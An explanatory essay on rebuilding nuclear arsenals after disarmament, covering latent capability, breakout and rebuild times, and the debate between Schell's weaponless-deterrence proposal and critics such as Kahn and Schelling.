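# Rebuilding nuclear weapons after disarmament: latent capability, rebuild times and deterrence without weapons

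## What disarmament leaves behind

Nuclear disarmament means reducing nuclear arsenals or, in its complete form, abolishing them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never declared its arsenal. South Africa is the only country to have built its own arsenal and then given it up. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up Soviet weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke apart. Governments have discussed abolition since 1946 and have always faced the difficulty that a state that can dismantle a weapon can usually make another.

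Specialists use the word "reconstitution" for rebuilding a nuclear arsenal after dismantling it. The rebuild time, from the decision to rearm to the first usable weapons, depends heavily on what the state kept. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2009), George Perkovich and James Acton argued that a state that destroyed its weapons, razed its weapons complex and opened its nuclear material to inspection would still be much better placed than other states to build a bomb, because its scientists, engineers and process workers would still know how. They expected such a state to need at least several months to rearm, and a state that deliberately kept its plants and staff ready to need only weeks.

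### What remains

Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, divide a weapons capability into fissile material, delivery vehicles, and the infrastructure and personnel of the weapons complex. The last category includes plants, component factories, documents and people, some of which are harder to remove than others.

Fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, is the hardest ingredient of a nuclear weapon to obtain and the one governments have most practice in destroying. Uranium has been much easier to dispose of than plutonium. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium and sell it to the United States as fuel for power stations. American monitors could not watch the most sensitive stages, such as dismantling the weapons, but they took measurements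 between stages, and Russian monitors watched American plants turn the diluted uranium into reactor fuel. In 2000 the two governments each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, but they fell out over the method, and the programme petered out about a decade and a half later. Its standard, proposed by the US National Academy of Sciences in 1994, was fairly modest. It required making weapons plutonium about as hard to get at as the plutonium in spent civilian reactor fuel, but not eliminating it.

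A state can open to inspection whatever it does not destroy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that checks civil nuclear programmes, already keeps accounts of nuclear material in most countries without nuclear weapons. Its rules allow inspections to stop once material is "practically irrecoverable". Mayhew and colleagues note that the agency has never formally defined the phrase, and that experts at a 1989 meeting tried and failed to supply technical criteria.

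Fissile material comes mainly from enrichment plants for uranium and reprocessing plants for plutonium. A state can tear these plants down. France has been decommissioning the enrichment plant, reprocessing plant and reactor that supplied its weapons programme, according to the Japanese disarmament site Hiroshima for Peace, and it finished dismantling its nuclear test sites in 1998. But the civil nuclear industry uses the same kinds of plant. Mayhew and colleagues argue that closing all of them would end nuclear power, since nobody could then make the fuel, and they expect many states, including developing countries, to refuse. Former nuclear states would therefore probably demolish their military plants and let inspectors into the civil ones. Inspections would give other states warning of misuse, but the plants would still be able to make fissile material.

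Factories for weapon components are harder to justify on civilian grounds, which makes them easier to ban outright. South Africa set a precedent by giving the IAEA unusually wide access. Inspectors could confirm that the country had decommissioned the programme's facilities, destroyed the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, and either destroyed the specialised equipment or converted it to peaceful use. That programme was small, though, whereas the United States still has eight sites in its weapons complex, down from 14 in 1980. Finished parts may also prove harder to find than the factories that made them. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, recalls that in the mid-1990s the United States built up a stock of certain non-nuclear components to cover its needs while it closed some plants and opened smaller ones. He observes that such a stock could be kept almost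 anywhere.

Delivery vehicles, meaning the missiles and aircraft that carry the weapons, are large and expensive, so arms control treaties have usually counted them rather than warheads. Destroying them is feasible. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a whole class of ground-launched missiles in three years, and inspections continued for another ten. But states may be unwilling to destroy them, because nearly every delivery vehicle outside the American and Russian long-range forces can also carry conventional weapons. An air force is unlikely to scrap its strike aircraft just because they once had a nuclear role. The usual compromise is to convert delivery vehicles to conventional use, which can lead to disputes. When the United States converted some of its strategic bombers under the 1991 START treaty, Russia complained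 that the conversions could be reversed with time and effort.

Documents are easy to destroy, but nobody can prove that a state has destroyed them all. Perkovich and Acton, in the Carnegie Endowment study, compare this problem to the weapon designs sold by the network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. Investigators cannot now establish how many copies of those designs exist or who has them. South Africa even wiped the software from its weapons programme. Mayhew and colleagues think that would be much more difficult today, and they are probably right.

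The people who know how to make the weapons would remain. Much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and that nobody has fully written down, or perhaps could. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, on whom Perkovich and Acton rely here, give the example of machinists, who need great skill to make parts good enough for a nuclear weapon, even with computer-controlled tools, and acquire it at the bench. A government could not erase such knowledge without "committing gross violations of human rights", as the Carnegie Endowment study puts it, but could manage it to some extent. Monitors could follow what former weapons scientists publish, and a treaty could make it an international crime to help a rearmament programme and oblige citizens to report one. But tracking publications would miss process workers, who publish nothing, and closer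 surveillance would run into privacy rights. Beyond these measures, governments can only wait as the people who have the knowledge age, and whether it would then die out is disputed.

In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), Nick Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, treats a weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, and disarmament as the "unmaking" of that system. On this view, a retired machinist and a mothballed plant matter less once no institution connects them. Christopher Ford, a former US special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, argues in the New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* that states which built nuclear weapons from scratch once could do it again, so strict irreversibility is a fiction. The two positions can be reconciled by treating irreversibility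 as most recent writers do, as a matter of degree: how hard, slow and expensive it would be to undo disarmament. Ford is right that rebuilding never becomes impossible, and Ritchie's argument concerns how difficult it can become.

### Breakout time and rebuild time

Nuclear latency is the condition of having much of what is needed to build nuclear weapons without having built them. A threshold state has very high latency and could build a weapon soon after deciding to. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, put "soon" at roughly three to six months for a first device. They reserve "latency" for capability that a state has accumulated without meaning to create a weapons option, and call deliberate accumulation "hedging", though other writers often use the two terms interchangeably. They also count a state as a threshold state only if it sought that position on purpose.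 Judged only by how quickly it could build a weapon, a nuclear state that had just disarmed and still employed its weapons staff could easily count as a threshold state.

Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement in order to acquire what it forbids. In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time is the time needed to produce enough fissile material for one weapon, not the time the whole breakout takes. A simple timeline with invented numbers shows the difference for a state that starts without any fissile material.

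| Month | What has happened | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The government decides to rearm | Both clocks start |
| 3 | It has enough fissile material for one weapon | End of the breakout time |
| 8 | It has a first usable weapon and a way to deliver it | End of the rebuild time |

The five months in between are spent on requirements other than fissile material. Levite and Dalton list four: building a working warhead, pairing it with a delivery vehicle, preparing the armed forces to handle it, and having a strategy for the whole effort. A well-prepared state can do much of this in parallel, which narrows the gap but cannot close it completely, because no state can finish a weapon before it has the material. A state that had secretly held back enough material for a bomb would have a breakout time of zero, but might still need months to produce a weapon.

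Iran's case shows that a country can be much closer to having the fissile material for a bomb than to having the bomb itself. In February 2023 a senior American defence official said that Iran could produce one bomb's worth of fissile material in about 12 days. This estimate, known as a breakout time, did not include the time Iran would need to turn the material into a bomb.

Diplomats use the shorter measure because fissile material is the easiest part of a weapons programme to observe and count, and because the IAEA has a mandate to monitor nuclear material, while no international body has one for warhead work or missiles. Levite and Dalton accept these reasons but warn that the resulting figures can be very misleading. Rebuild times also need care, because analysts do not always measure to the same point. Mayhew and colleagues, for instance, count a state as having rearmed only when it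 has produced ten or more weapons, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. This gives a longer rebuild time than measuring to the first bomb.

### Capability kept on purpose and capability left over

Two states could have the same rebuild time for very different reasons. Ford calls the ability to rebuild "Tier One" if a state deliberately maintains it as insurance against future threats, and "Tier Two" if the state has it anyway as a by-product of civil nuclear technology and materials.

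American policy since the Cold War is the standard example of Tier One thinking, although the United States has never come close to zero nuclear weapons. In 1994 the Clinton administration adopted a strategy of "lead and hedge", under which the country would cut its deployed weapons and keep others in storage in case relations with Russia worsened. The Bush administration planned to rely less over time on stored weapons and more on the capacity to design and manufacture new ones. Ford, who defended that policy in office, notes that the Obama administration's 2010 review took the same approach. In each case potential weapons replaced some of the real ones, but thousands of real ones remained. American experience therefore does not settle the much bigger question of whether potential weapons could replace the last real ones.

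Japan is the usual example of Tier Two. It has had many of the technical capabilities for nuclear weapons since the 1970s, especially plutonium reprocessing, and Levite and Dalton judge that it could probably develop weapons within months. They find little public evidence that Tokyo has active plans for a weapons option, though it is reviewing its long-standing principles against possessing, making or hosting nuclear weapons. Japan's capability is advanced, but many countries have some. Ford cites 1997 figures that perhaps 40 countries were technically capable of building nuclear weapons and 22 possessed or controlled separated plutonium.

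The distinction matters because a treaty could prohibit Tier One but could do little to restrict Tier Two. In a shorter essay, *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?* (2010), Ford argues that as long as dual-use technology and fissile material remain in the world, at least some countries will be able to bring nuclear weapons back. The tiers differ in purpose, and an outsider cannot always tell what a reprocessing plant is for. A former nuclear state that wanted to keep a Tier One capability under a ban would therefore have good reason to describe it as Tier Two.

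### Deterrence, crisis stability and three positions

Two ideas from nuclear strategy, deterrence and crisis stability, recur throughout the dispute. Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from an action by leading it to expect to lose more than it would gain. It works only if the opponent believes that the threatening state can carry out the threat and might do so. Crisis stability means that neither side sees an advantage in acting first, even at the height of a confrontation. It is fairly strong between two states with missile submarines that would survive a surprise attack, because striking first would not save either from retaliation. If both states had instead disarmed and kept one well-known weapons plant each, crisis stability might be very weak, since each could gain a great deal by bombing the other's plant or by finishing a weapon first.

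The ability to rebuild nuclear weapons will outlast the weapons, and writers on disarmament have drawn three conclusions from this. Some, following Jonathan Schell's 1984 book *The Abolition*, would maintain that ability so that any state tempted to cheat would expect the others to rearm in reply. Others, including the strategists Thomas Schelling and Kenneth Waltz, distrust it because they expect a serious crisis to set off a race to rearm, in which the winner might be tempted to use its first weapons. A third group would let the ability fade by closing the plants and training no new specialists, until the former nuclear states would find building a bomb about as hard as any other state would.

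## The case for deterrence by the ability to rebuild

The idea of weaponless deterrence, in which states hold no nuclear weapons but deter breakout by being able to build them in reply, is almost as old as the bomb. In January 1946 the American government set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study the controls and safeguards it would need for atomic energy (Acheson 1946). A board of consultants under David Lilienthal did the detailed work, and their plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, contains an early version of the idea.

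### Spreading the plants, 1946

The board saw "no promise of adequate security" in a treaty banning atomic weapons with inspectors to enforce it. It proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should run everything dangerous: the raw materials, the plants that make fissile material, and research on explosives. Countries would run the rest under licence, including most other research and the safer kinds of power reactor.

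The dangerous plants would still have to stand in some country, and that country could seize them. The board conceded that any guards the Authority posted would be a token force against the host's army. In 1946 the plants and laboratories that had produced the first bombs were all in the United States, so other governments could either trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own. The board therefore wanted the Authority to run similar plants in the other major powers, so that a country that seized the ones within its borders would gain little, because the others could seize theirs. If the plan broke down, the board wrote, the United States would have time to "take over the available facilities" and prepare for atomic war.

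The plants would therefore have to be divided among countries on strategic grounds. A government could consider its need for electricity when choosing where on its territory to put a plant, but a shortage of coal would not entitle it to more than its share.

The board also wanted to slow down any country that seized a plant. It asked for small stockpiles, diluted where possible, and for plants that were hard to misuse. Under these conditions, according to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. Everyone would know when that year began, since a government could hardly hide its seizure of an international plant. The board attached great importance to danger signals that were "clear, simple, and vivid".

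President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch amended it, the Soviet Union rejected the amended version, and nobody has tried anything like it since. The plan's logic was sound for the kind of breakout it addressed, which starts with an unmistakable act, but a government that secretly built its own plant would give no such signal. To guard against that, the board proposed international control of uranium and other raw materials, which it regarded as the Authority's first job and a condition of all the others.

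For several decades afterwards, strategists treated the ability to produce weapons as a supplement to the weapons they already had. Ford identifies Herman Kahn, a strategist known for his detailed analyses of nuclear war, as the best-known example. Kahn argued in 1960 that a "mobilization base", an industry ready to expand arms production quickly, might be most valuable under arms control. In a later book he explained that such a base would make breakout unprofitable, because Soviet leaders considering cheating on a treaty would have to expect an accelerated arms race in response. He did not think a mobilization base would make it safe to give up nuclear weapons altogether, and he became a critic of that idea.

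### Schell's argument

In *The Abolition* (1984), Jonathan Schell, a staff writer at *The New Yorker*, argued that states could abolish nuclear weapons and still deter one another through their ability to rebuild them. Schell did not admire deterrence, and he refused to support any use of nuclear weapons or any threat to use them. But earlier plans for abolition had all seemed to need an authority above the nations to enforce them, and he saw that almost no government wanted one. He therefore looked for a way to abolish the weapons that would work among rival states as they are.

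1. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons, so the states that give them up will remain able to make them again.
2. If one state broke the agreement and started to build an arsenal, the states it threatened would build arsenals too.
3. The state that broke out would soon face something like the old balance of terror, instead of a defenceless world.
4. A government that foresaw this would expect to gain nothing from breaking out.
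5. States can therefore dismantle their weapons, and deterrence will remain.

Schell argued that the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, usually cited as an argument against disarmament, is "just the thing that would make abolition possible". If only one state had this knowledge, a ban would leave the others at its mercy. When all of them have it, each can respond to another's rearmament with its own, so that, in Schell's words, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation".

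The argument depends mostly on its third step, and an example with invented numbers shows what that step requires. Suppose that two disarmed states each need three months to build a first few weapons and a year to build an arsenal large enough to win a war. One starts in secret, and the other finds out after two months and starts at once. The first state has weapons at the end of month three and the second at the end of month five, so the first has a monopoly for two months. But it will not have its decisive arsenal until month twelve, and by then its rival will have had weapons for seven months. In general, if both sides rebuild at the same speed, the monopoly lasts as long as the delay in detection. If the rival takes longer to build its first weapons, the monopoly lasts longer by the difference.

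The argument is strong against the danger Schell described, that of a state "suddenly and swiftly" building an overwhelming arsenal. It is weaker if a state could force a surrender with a handful of weapons held for two months. Kahn, Schelling and Waltz all had similar worries about crises in a disarmed world.

The scheme is appealing because it requires so little trust. Schell wanted the agreement enforced, in a passage that The New York Review of Books quoted in 1984, "not by any world police force" but by each nation's knowledge that a breakdown would benefit nobody. Acton (2016), in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, observes that the idea draws on the same "self-help" reasoning as realism, the school of thought in which states have to look after their own security because nobody else will. Realists normally argue that disarmament cannot work, but Schell offered them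 a version that assumes rivalry will continue.

Twenty-five years later Schell still thought that only the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons could enforce abolition against a great power. In *The Power of Abolition*, a reply to Perkovich and Acton, he pointed out that they had not considered what to do if a great power broke the agreement. If Russia did so, he wrote, other countries could do nothing to stop it except return to nuclear arms. It is hard to disagree, because although sanctions or air strikes might stop a small state, nobody would try to disarm Russia by force.

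Schell argued that his plan would keep deterrence but make its most frightening features much milder, without removing them. A state with missiles on alert can destroy another within the hour, perhaps because of a false alarm, whereas one that must first build its weapons has weeks to discover a mistake or change its mind. Some readers on the disarmament side wanted more. McFarlane (1984), in *The Abolition*, a review for a Canadian peace newspaper, complained that the plan continued a policy of deterrence and did not lead decisively away from annihilation. That description is accurate, and Schell himself called the plan an extension of the doctrine.

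### What the agreement would need

Schell did not think that knowledge alone would be enough to deter. The agreement would permit and regulate "considerable preparations for the manufacture of nuclear arms", and states would hold themselves at a defined level of readiness to rearm. That level would have to be the same for all of them. If one state could rearm in a month and another needed six, the faster one would have a nuclear monopoly for about five months, even if its rival noticed the breakout on the first day.

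Schell's readers disagreed from the start about how fast a state could rearm. Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British defence ministry, reviewed *The Abolition* with some scorn and summed up its message as "agree to agree". In an exchange that The New York Review of Books printed that October, a reader, John Clarke, replied that Zuckerman had missed the central idea. Clarke explained that Schell hoped experts could show deterrence would remain credible if states could rearm in about a month. Zuckerman answered that no country could rearm in a month if it had got rid of everything it had before. He may well have been right about such a country, but Schell's states would not have got rid of everything. Perkovich and Acton later estimated that a state that kept its plants and staff ready could rebuild in weeks, which is close to what Schell hoped for.

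Under Schell's scheme, inspectors must look for hidden weapons and secret production, as under any ban, and also check that no state has exceeded the agreed level of readiness. Both tasks matter more than they did in the 1946 plan, under which the Authority would have owned the dangerous plants and a breakout would have begun with an open seizure. Under Schell's scheme, national governments own the plants, so a state could begin a breakout in secret. Inspectors shorten the time it takes to detect a breakout, and so the time during which only the violator has nuclear weapons.

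Schell also wanted defences against nuclear attack, which surprised people in 1984, when President Reagan's "Star Wars" programme had made missile defence a cause of the right. *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism*, a critique in The New Republic, listed Schell's steps in order as a freeze on arsenals, an agreement to abolish them, and then strategic defences, and remarked that the pages on defences could have come from the Pentagon. But defences make sense after abolition, because a system that stops a few dozen warheads is nearly useless against thousands but might be very useful against a state that has hidden five. That state would need a bigger arsenal to be sure of getting through, which would take longer to build and be harder to hide.

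Real defences may not be good enough. O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, judged in his working paper *Thinking About Global Zero* (2010) that stopping even a single warhead from a predictable direction, without advanced countermeasures, would be a good result for the missile defences of the time. Defences have improved since then, but to protect a city they must stop every nuclear warhead aimed at it.

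Finally, the ability to rebuild has to survive an attack, because the argument depends on the attacked state being able to rebuild its weapons and retaliate. A state could build many well-protected plants far apart. It might also want to hide some of them, but inspectors would be looking for hidden plants.

By 2009 Schell no longer described this arrangement as the final goal. He still held that latent capacity "can never be entirely erased", but he wanted states to take further steps "below zero" after abolition. The last would be a law making possession of a nuclear weapon a crime against humanity. Such steps would presumably reduce states' readiness to rebuild over time, but he did not explain how they would affect the ability to respond to a great power that cheated.

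### Designs with real numbers

After the Cold War, people much closer to the American defence establishment took up the idea and put numbers to it. Ted Gold and Rich Wagner, two defence consultants, laid the groundwork in a 1990 paper that covered weapons of all kinds. They argued that research and development "casts a long shadow forward", because a rival can see what a country could deploy and may decide that an arms build-up is not worth starting. They proposed small standing forces backed by a "virtual deployment" of systems developed until they could be deployed within a known time, then put on hold.

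A 1993 RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force applied this idea to nuclear weapons under the name "virtual abolition". The major powers would cut their arsenals to the small number they needed to deter nuclear attacks on their homelands and rely on production capacity for the rest, under intrusive international inspection. Roger Molander and Peter Wilson, who co-wrote the study, wanted the United States to be able to rebuild many hundreds of weapons, or even one or two thousand, within months. Rebuilding on that scale would be a large industrial undertaking, and the few remaining weapons would give their owners some protection while it was under way.

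In a 1995 article and a 1997 book, the security scholar Michael Mazarr developed a different design, which he called a virtual nuclear arsenal. States would keep nearly everything, including missiles, guidance sets, fissile material and warheads, but in separate pieces. They would have no weapons ready for use but could reassemble a few dozen within days or weeks.

At a Hoover Institution conference in 2010, the physicist Sidney Drell and the geophysicist Raymond Jeanloz looked for a form of nuclear deterrence that could work without nuclear weapons. In Ford's reading, they were fairly sympathetic to a deterrent based on the ability to rebuild weapons, but they warned that it was not yet clear that a world without nuclear weapons could be strategically stable. Of these proposals, Michael O'Hanlon's, from the same year, leaves states with the least capacity to rebuild.

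| Design | What states keep | What returns, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal, 1946 | International plants and small stocks of material, spread among the major powers | Enough weapons to affect a war, in a year or more |
| Schell, 1984 | Preparations for manufacture at an agreed level of readiness, with defences | An arsenal to match the violator's, starting in about a month by Clarke's account |
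| RAND, 1993 | A small number of real weapons, and production capacity | Many hundreds of weapons or more, in months |
| Mazarr, 1997 | Warheads, missiles, guidance sets and fissile material, kept apart | A few dozen weapons, in days or weeks |
| O'Hanlon, 2010 | Plans, access to experts and dormant facilities, but no fissile material at the ready | A modest number of weapons, in months |

The designs that allow the fastest response also give up the least. Mazarr's states can answer a breakout within days because they keep their warheads and fissile material, so their own breakout time is zero from the start. Many people would hesitate to call that disarmament, and O'Hanlon explicitly rejects it because disassembled weapons with material at hand would keep nuclear arms too close to the centre of military planning. RAND's states have not disarmed either, since they still have some bombs. Schell's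 and O'Hanlon's designs do reach zero, but their states would respond more slowly.

How much the slower reply matters depends on the kind of cheating. A rival that needs a few months to rebuild is probably fast enough if the cheater has to build its weapons from the beginning and the rival notices early, but it is too slow if the cheater has hidden twenty finished warheads. Only the weapons that remain under RAND's design, or something close to Mazarr's assembly kits, could answer that threat quickly. The designs that actually abolish nuclear weapons therefore depend much more on inspectors to make sure nobody has a hidden stock.

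### A treaty with a right to rebuild

O'Hanlon's version is the most detailed on law and procedure, which the others largely neglect. He supports a world without nuclear weapons but argues that the treaty must include a way to end it. He thinks the United States should have a fairly robust plan for rebuilding weapons before it begins to negotiate, though the facilities and materials behind the plan should not be robust. He suggests that the country keep dormant facilities at a place such as Los Alamos, where it could reassemble a team of weapons experts and build a modest number of warheads within months. Other countries could do the same.

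The treaty would give states the right to withdraw temporarily and rearm. O'Hanlon would allow this if another state openly violated the treaty, or was strongly suspected of doing so, since proof might come too late. He would also allow it in response to an advanced biological weapon, such as a modified smallpox virus against which the attacker had secretly vaccinated its own people. Brookings' *The Vision of Nuclear Disarmament* (2010), the opening chapter of the book that grew out of the working paper, adds a major power's extremely threatening build-up of conventional forces. The working paper also includes genocide with conventional weapons. Looking back at the Second World War, O'Hanlon doubts that the United States should have given up the bomb even if it had known that Germany and Japan could not get one.

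A state that wanted to rearm would bear the burden of proof and present its case to the UN Security Council and to a "contact group" of countries with differing political views. The group could examine secret intelligence and, for the United States, might include Brazil and India as well as close allies. Neither body could stop the state from rearming. O'Hanlon proposes that Washington announce in advance that it might rearm in an extreme case over the Council's objection, under the right of self-defence in the UN Charter.

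His main argument for such generous terms is that states would break stricter ones. A government that believed an enemy was building a bomb would not wait for permission, and the treaty would collapse when it was most needed. Countries that rely on American protection, such as Japan, might also build their own weapons if they thought the United States had given up the option for good.

Both points are persuasive, but the long list of grounds for rearming has a drawback. In Schell's scheme a state rearms only if another already has, so states can keep the peace by keeping the agreement. Under O'Hanlon's treaty a state could keep every nuclear promise and still see a rival legally rearm in response to its tank divisions or a suspicious laboratory, which would give it a good reason to rearm too. O'Hanlon's main safeguard is that governments would not pursue a treaty until they had largely settled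 the disputes most likely to cause a great-power war, including those over Taiwan, Kashmir, and Russia's relations with Georgia and Ukraine. That condition has looked more distant since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Supporters of weaponless deterrence argue that, even if all these designs seem too risky, civil industry will leave many countries with a latent capability anyway. Garry George, in a 2009 report for Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, expected that capability to spread as science and computing improve. If George is right, some states will be able to rearm in any disarmed world, and states can choose only whether to agree on how ready each of them may be. This is a strong reason to plan for rearmament rather than assume it will not happen, but it does not follow that states should deliberately maintain a high level of readiness.

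### American practice since the Cold War

The United States has already tried part of the idea, in its 1994 "lead and hedge" strategy and the policies that followed. The 1994 hedge included stored warheads, as well as missiles and bombers with room to carry them again.

The Bush administration had a technical as well as a strategic reason for planning to rely on production capacity instead of stored warheads. In a 2008 paper, the Departments of Energy and Defense explained that the United States kept a significant reserve because it could not produce new warheads, so if one type developed a fault, only stored warheads of another type could replace it. A "responsive" infrastructure that could design and build replacements when needed would make many of these spares unnecessary. The Obama administration also expected restored plants to allow further cuts in the reserve.

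Ford concludes that replacing existing weapons with the ability to build new ones is worthwhile even if it could never get a country to zero weapons. The record supports the more limited claim that American officials were willing to plan cuts based on a future production capacity, but would not give up the reserve until they had that capacity.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to 2,200 deployed warheads but let the United States store the ones it removed as a hedge. A commentary in The Nation objected that storing them signalled to Russia that the Americans might one day find 2,200 weapons too few and again need 10,000. The treaty also required only three months' notice of withdrawal instead of the usual six. The objection is fair, and it bears on weaponless deterrence generally. The American reserve was unilateral, with no agreed ceiling and no inspectors to count it. Under Schell's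 "defined state of readiness", each side would at least have known how large a rearmament it had to fear.

The United States still hedges in this way, but with less emphasis on making cuts possible. The Biden administration's 2022 review dropped hedging against an uncertain future from the official roles of nuclear weapons, yet the country kept its reserve warheads and continued rebuilding its production plants. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian deployed warheads, expired in February 2026, which removed a legal obstacle to putting stored warheads back on missiles. In a talk that August, *Integrating Strategy and Capability Development for Deterrence in the New Security Environment*, Ford (2026) put the "two-peer" problem, the need to deter two nuclear near-peers at the same time with a single set of forces, at the top of the country's challenges. For a government with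 that worry, stored warheads and working factories are mainly a way to enlarge the arsenal.

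## The case that rearmament would become a race

Schell's critics mostly agree with him that states would rearm if one broke the agreement, but they doubt that states would wait for that. In a serious crisis, each government would have to consider that the others might already have started rearming, and it might decide to start first. The critics also ask what the first state to rearm would do during the monopoly window, when it has weapons and its rivals do not.

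### Hidden stocks and preventive war

Herman Kahn, who valued a mobilization base only as a support for arms control, raised both worries in 1960, long before Schell wrote. Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, collects the relevant passages from Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War*. Kahn wrote that it would be "child's play" for the United States, the Soviet Union or Britain to hide hundreds of bombs, because bombs keep fairly well and old designs are fairly easy to get working again. He inferred that nobody could enforce a total ban. Other states would need nuclear weapons of their own to counter a hidden stock, and if they kept some, they would not have disarmed. Schell answered that they could build some afterwards, which helps only if they have enough time.

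A hidden stock matters much more when nobody else has weapons. If two states have 1,000 warheads each and one hides another 20, its arsenal grows by 2 per cent. If both have promised to have none, the same 20 warheads are the only ones in the world. Ford recounts that Kahn wanted the effect of any violation to be small compared with the existing balance, so he preferred arsenals large enough to withstand a nasty surprise.

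Kahn (1960) described how a war might follow the collapse of an agreement. One side has a lead, either because it evaded the inspectors or because it can rearm faster. It does not want the world to go through another arms race, and it concludes that it would do everyone a service by going to war to stop its opponent from rearming. It would be most tempted soon after the collapse, while arsenals were still small and a war that went badly would do less damage than one fought with the old, larger arsenals. Kahn complained that most writers looked only at the day the agreement broke down and ignored the following year or two, when he thought war rather likely.

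Kahn also expected disarmament to revive wars of conquest. In 1960 he believed that hardly any leader, except someone like Hitler, would start a war for gain, because the consequences were too terrible and too uncertain. If states disarmed until the available weapons were much less terrible, he wrote, the possibility of such wars would return. Schell presented a milder form of deterrence as an advantage of his plan. Kahn's point is that milder deterrence may also deter less, and Schell's supporters have never really answered it.

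### Schelling's nervous world

Thomas Schelling, an economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on conflict and cooperation, first examined deterrence under total disarmament in a 1962 article for *Foreign Affairs*. He returned to the subject in 2009, after Henry Kissinger and three other senior American statesmen had called for a world without nuclear weapons. He complained that hardly anyone was asking whether such a world would be safer than one with some nuclear weapons.

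Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, began by asking what it means to "have" the bomb. He noted that Switzerland doesn't really have an army, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. He thought the useful way to describe any country's nuclear status was a schedule of how many weapons it could produce by what date. On this view, former nuclear states could still produce weapons after disarmament, but it would take them longer.

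Schelling assumed that governments would hide fissile material. He wrote that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, or could sit at the bottom of a well, where water would block the radiation from reaching detectors. The only obstacle he worried about was a whistle-blower. He argued that a responsible government would want material available in case of war, and would have to assume that other responsible governments had done the same.

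Schelling was mainly concerned about war. The world had no nuclear weapons in 1939, and the war that began that year produced them. In a disarmed world, as soon as a major war looked likely, every government with the means to build them would have to expect the others to start. He imagined what the first to finish might do. It could use its first weapons on the enemy's weapons plants while it built more and demanded surrender. It could threaten to do so unless the enemy stopped work and admitted inspectors, or saboteurs, to search the country. Or it could attack the enemy's leadership. He remarked that all of these would be in the interest of self-defence.

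Schelling allowed that a better outcome was possible, in which the rivals quickly agreed to build small deterrent forces together, under the inspectors already there to verify disarmament. He gave this possibility only one sentence and held out little hope for it. It deserves more attention, because governments could negotiate the terms in advance. O'Hanlon's proposed treaty, which includes a procedure for lawful rearmament, is a partial step toward this.

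Without such an agreement, Schelling expected the United States, Russia, China, Israel and perhaps a dozen others to keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans", practise them, and list one another's nuclear plants as targets. He wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis" and that this would be "a nervous world".

He found the present fairly reassuring by comparison. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for more than 63 years, though nuclear states had fought several wars against opponents without the bomb. He attributed this to a taboo against use and, separately, to mutual deterrence. He supported deep cuts and saw no sign of an arms race among the nuclear powers. That last judgement no longer holds now that the American and Russian limits on deployed warheads are gone. The fair comparison in 2026 is between a possible race to rebuild and an arms competition among states that already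 have the weapons.

### Mobilisation in 1914 and missiles off alert

The sceptics' favourite precedent is the outbreak of the First World War. Schelling set it out in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, which the Isegoria blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) quotes at length. The continental powers relied on reservists and railways, and whichever army reached the frontier first would have a large advantage. A country prepared for war by taking the same steps it would take to launch one, so its neighbours could not tell caution from aggression. Russia's choice was particularly bad because full mobilisation would threaten Germany, while partial mobilisation against Austria would leave Russia exposed, since it could not turn the partial plan into the full one.

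Germany's Schlieffen Plan required it to win major victories before Russia finished its slow mobilisation, so a defensive move by Russia set off a German offensive. Schelling thought that rearmament from zero could work in the same way if the two sides needed different amounts of time. The side that expected to finish first would expect to dominate the other, and it would only have to win what he called "the rearmament race" to win the war.

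The analogy with 1914 is weak in some respects. Armies then mobilised in days. States that kept their warheads in pieces, as in Mazarr's design, might be about as quick, but states that had to make new weapons would probably need weeks or months, which leaves more time for diplomacy. The generals of 1914 also believed that they could not halt the trains without wrecking the timetable, whereas a government can stop work at a weapons plant at any time and let inspectors confirm it. The reward for being first does carry over. Schelling observed that if the powers of 1914 had been islands, the technology of the time would have favoured the defender, and nobody would have gained much by hurrying. A disarmed world would be safe from a race to the extent that governments could ensure that a state which started rearming late could still defend itself.

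Strategists have had almost the same argument about taking missiles off alert. Supporters of "de-alerting" want to make nuclear weapons slower to use, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles, so that no leader has to decide within minutes whether a warning is genuine. Ford describes weaponless deterrence as an extreme form of the same policy, since in both cases a state relies on forces it must prepare before it can use them. Opponents of de-alerting predict that in a crisis each side would rush to put its missiles back on alert, that the faster side might be tempted to strike, and that both would secretly keep a few missiles ready all along.

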